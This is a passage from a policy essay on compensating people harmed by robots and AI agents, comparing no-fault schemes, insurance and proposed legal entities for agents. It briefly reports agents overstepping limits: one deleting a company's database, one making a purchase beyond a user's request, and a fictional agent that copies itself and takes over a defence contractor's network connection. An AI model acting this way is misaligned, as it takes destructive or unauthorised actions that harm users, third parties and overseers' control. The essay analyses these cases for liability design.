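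The first tier of a similar rule for robots would fully compensate the cyclist. The second tier mainly helps when evidence is missing, because a company that has lost its records can't prove that it was careful. But it wouldn't help in the earlier example, where a botched update caused 30 of 100 collisions and nobody knew which. For any one collision, the company could show a 70 percent chance that the update was not the cause, which would be enough proof in an ordinary civil court.

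Airlines are also easier to regulate than the deployers of agents, because they need licences and insurance and know who their passengers are. The cyclist is a bystander, and the Convention would not protect a bystander, such as someone on the ground hit by a falling aircraft.

### Two no-fault schemes

New Zealand's accident scheme and the US vaccine injury programme both pay for harm even when everyone was careful, but they differ in almost every other way. New Zealand's scheme began in 1974 and covers nearly every accidental injury. The US programme covers one kind of product, and Congress created it in 1986 when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market.

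| | New Zealand | US vaccine programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who funds it | Employers, earners and vehicle owners, with taxes covering people who don't earn | A tax of $0.75 per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents |
| Qualifying injuries | Physical injuries from accidents, and some injuries from medical treatment, work and sexual crimes | Serious or lasting injuries that appear on an official table or that the claimant proves a covered vaccine caused |
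| What it pays | Treatment, rehabilitation, 80 percent of lost earnings, and a lump sum for lasting impairment | Medical costs, lost earnings, up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death |
| Right to sue | No damages for a covered injury, except to punish outrageous conduct | Survives if the claimant tries the programme first and rejects the outcome, but not for design defects |
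| Cost | Earners pay NZ$1.75 per NZ$100 of income from April 2026 | More than $5 billion in compensation since 1988 |

Suppose $120,000 of the cyclist's loss is treatment and $80,000 is lost earnings. In New Zealand, the scheme would cover the treatment and about $64,000 of the earnings, or $184,000 in total. The cyclist would get a little less than a successful lawsuit might bring, but would not need to identify the robot's developer or explain why the robot swerved. The scheme normally has 21 days to decide a straightforward claim, and if it misses the deadline, the law treats the claim as accepted.

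The vaccine programme is slower because it has to decide what caused the injury, and removing the question of fault doesn't save much time when causation is difficult to settle. Its table helps by listing injuries with time limits. If a severe allergic reaction begins within four hours of a tetanus vaccination, for example, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. Claimants with an unlisted injury have to prove causation, often with competing medical experts. The statute gives officials 240 days to decide, but a 2014 report by the US Government Accountability Office described a working target of about three and a half years on average.

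Road accidents involving robots would usually resemble New Zealand's easy cases, because a cyclist's injuries and damage to the robot are good evidence of a collision. Harm by software agents may be more like an unlisted vaccine injury, where the cause is harder to prove. For example, if a company discovers that its records are wrong, someone has to establish whether an agent, an employee or an old software bug altered them.

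### Abraham and Rabin's proposal

Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin adapted the no-fault idea to vehicles in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019). Under their proposal, manufacturers of highly automated vehicles would pay for all bodily injuries arising from the vehicles' operation. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect, and in return would lose the right to sue the manufacturer in tort. Abraham and Rabin thought courts would otherwise face long and expensive arguments about whether a driving algorithm was defective.

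Their proposal avoids one weakness of manufacturer residual liability, because the manufacturer pays whoever made the mistake and gains nothing by blaming an operator.

The proposal covers vehicles that can drive without supervision, and it would start only when highly automated vehicles made up about a quarter of registered vehicles. Until then, ordinary law would continue to apply. There is a reasonable case for waiting, since a manufacturer could otherwise have to pay for thousands of collisions that human motorists caused by driving into its cars. But victims of supervised machines most need help during this long transition.

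### What would a fund for software agents cover?

A fund needs covered events that an official can recognise quickly. A list like the vaccine table would work better than covering every loss an agent causes, which would include bad investments and unsatisfactory restaurant bookings. The list might include destroying an outsider's data, breaking into a computer, publishing private records and taking money without authority. If a log showed that an agent had done one of these things, the fund could presume that the agent caused the losses that typically follow.

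The PocketOS deletion would fit such a list, because PocketOS and Railway agreed on which command destroyed the database. The agent that bought a sponsorship in Davos is a harder case, because its user had asked for a speaking slot, and a fund that refunded every regretted purchase would insure people against the results of their own instructions. It would make sense to cover only third parties, who never agreed to rely on the agent.

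The fund would also have to cover pure economic loss to be of much use. Most harm by software agents is financial, but the British, German and New Zealand schemes concentrate on physical injury and property. Financial losses also spread. Deleting one firm's order book hurts its suppliers, then the suppliers' staff, then the café where the staff eat lunch. Legislators could limit claims to the owner of the deleted data and its direct customers, and have the fund pay for restoring the records plus, say, two weeks of lost sales. They could also make claimants bear the first part of each loss, so that firms still have a reason to keep backups.

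Insurance for agents is also hard to price. If an agent has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $20,000 loss, covering it costs $200 a year before expenses and profit. Car insurers can estimate such probabilities from decades of claims, but an agent may run on a new model within months, and last year's claims would then be for a different product. If the insurer knows only that the probability is between 0.1 and 5 percent, the right price could be anywhere from $20 to $1,000.

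An insurer that estimates its average losses correctly could still become insolvent. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, warn that failures may be correlated because many applications depend on a few models. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 of the agents just described. If they fail independently, it can expect about 100 losses a year, and the total will nearly always fall between $1.4 million and $2.6 million. If they all share a model, and each year there is a 1 percent chance that a faulty update makes them all fail, the average is still $2 million a year. But the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $200 million in a bad one, which is too much to cover from premiums of $2 million a year.

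Weil and colleagues, some of whom work for the insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa, favour compulsory insurance for some uses of AI. They argue that it would guarantee victims some money and let insurers offer lower premiums to companies that meet safety standards. They acknowledge that the largest disasters could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which may be more than private insurers can cover. A government would then have to set a maximum for private cover and decide whether taxpayers should pay for losses above it or leave victims to bear them.

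### What insurers cover now

Some insurers are limiting their exposure to AI claims. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Its broadest form for general business liability, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion for policies covering directors and professionals. This exclusion applies to any actual or alleged use, development or deployment of AI.

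Verisk's form defines generative AI by its ability to produce content such as text, images or code. A coding agent fits this definition, but a robot's steering system may not, so an insurer that added the exclusion might still have to pay if a court found the deployer liable to the cyclist. Standard American liability policies don't count electronic data as tangible property, so deleting the business's order records is not "property damage" even without an AI exclusion.

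Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered policies that pay if a model performs worse than its provider promised. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for claims arising from AI errors. These products mostly protect companies that make or use AI. Other people harmed by the AI are paid only if one of those companies owes them damages, so voluntary insurance doesn't compensate them when nobody is at fault.

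The business may do better with its own cyber insurance, which can pay for restoring data and for lost income even if no one else is liable. Goudkamp reports that the British government considered a similar option for vehicles, in which injured people would claim from their own insurers, but rejected it as too disruptive and costly. This approach would also make potential victims pay the premiums to cover harm caused by other people's machines.

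### Agents without a known owner

In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund, compensates the victims of drivers who are uninsured or can't be traced. According to the call for evidence, the government is working with the bureau on uninsured automated vehicles. A similar body could pay victims when nobody can find an agent's deployer. But agents don't have number plates as cars do, so dishonest or careless deployers could easily leave everyone else to pay for the harm their agents cause.

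In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe a fictional case set in 2030. A user lets an agent speed up a slow home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, federal investigators arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no company recognises the one that approved the plan.

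Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which identifiable people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would carry a digital certificate traceable to the A-corp and its owners. The owner would give the certificate to a managing agent, which could pass narrower permissions to other agents, such as spending up to $500.

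The certificate is also meant to give agents a reason to avoid harm. Arbel and colleagues think that agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so a managing agent would avoid harming people, and choose its subordinates carefully, if damages would drain the A-corp's funds. This argument doesn't depend on whether agents are conscious, but it does depend on their pursuing stable goals and weighing legal costs sensibly, which an agent that deletes a database to fix a login problem may not do.

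The proposal seems better suited to contracts than to accidents. A bank can refuse to lend to an agent that shows no certificate, but an agent that breaks into a server doesn't need one. Arbel and colleagues write that without a certificate, the A-corp has legally "done nothing". A court would need another rule for harmful acts that an agent never signed. Otherwise, the worst conduct would be the hardest to attribute. Arbel and colleagues expect that voluntary adoption won't be enough, and they discuss a registry and legal mandates. If important computer systems rejected uncertified requests, fewer agents could act anonymously.

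Identification also doesn't guarantee payment. Arbel and colleagues would hold owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have averted, so when nobody is at fault, only the A-corp's own assets would cover the harm. If it has $50,000 and owes $200,000, the victim is $150,000 short. Registration would work better if each A-corp also had to carry insurance or keep a minimum amount of money.

### Does pooling the cost weaken prevention?

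The standard objection to these schemes is that people take less care when a common fund pays. New Zealand's scheme is open to this objection because, if a delivery robot doesn't count as a motor vehicle, compensation for a cyclist it injures probably comes from the levy on earnings. The cyclist then helps to fund the payment, which has little effect on the robot company.

Evidence from American car insurance is mixed on whether limiting lawsuits leads to more fatal accidents. In the 1970s, some states restricted lawsuits over road accidents and had victims claim from their own insurers. Elisabeth Landes (1982), in *Insurance, Liability, and Accidents*, found that this led to more fatal accidents, but a 2001 study of the same reforms by David Loughran of the research organisation RAND found no such effect. Drivers can also be killed in a crash, which gives them a reason to be careful that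 a robot company lacks.

A company's financial incentive to prevent collisions depends on how the fund sets contributions. Suppose ten robot companies share the cost of their collisions equally. One of them could spend $400,000 a year on automatic brakes that would prevent three collisions costing $600,000 in total. Its own contribution would fall by only $60,000, so it has no financial reason to buy them. If its contribution depended entirely on its own claims, it would save the full $600,000. If the fund combined the two methods, the brakes would pay for themselves only if the company's own claims determined at least 63 percent of its contribution.

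Small companies have too few claims for an insurer to judge their safety from their own records. A company that averages 0.3 collisions a year will have none in about 74 percent of years, and one that is twice as safe will have none in about 86 percent. A year without claims is therefore weak evidence that a company is safer. Insurers could learn much more by combining the records of every company that uses the same robot. Across 1,000 such companies, they would see about 300 collisions a year with the less safe robot and about 150 with the safer one, and could charge more for the less safe one.

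Letting insurers recover money from developers can also restore the incentive. In the earlier product liability example, expert evidence cost $150,000 and gave the cyclist an even chance of winning $200,000, so suing wasn't worthwhile. An insurer that had already paid 100 cyclists hurt by the same flaw could buy that evidence once and have an even chance of recovering $20 million. Developers might therefore face more claims over real defects when insurers pay first than when each victim has to sue alone.

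However, an insurer can't recover the residual loss from the developer, because the developer owed the victim nothing for it. A developer that could prevent three more collisions by spending $400,000 on research will lose money from those collisions only if higher premiums lead customers to buy a competitor's robot. A legislature could change this by letting insurers recover from developers without proving a defect. The cyclist would still receive the $200,000 first, and the insurer and the developer could dispute the logs afterwards.
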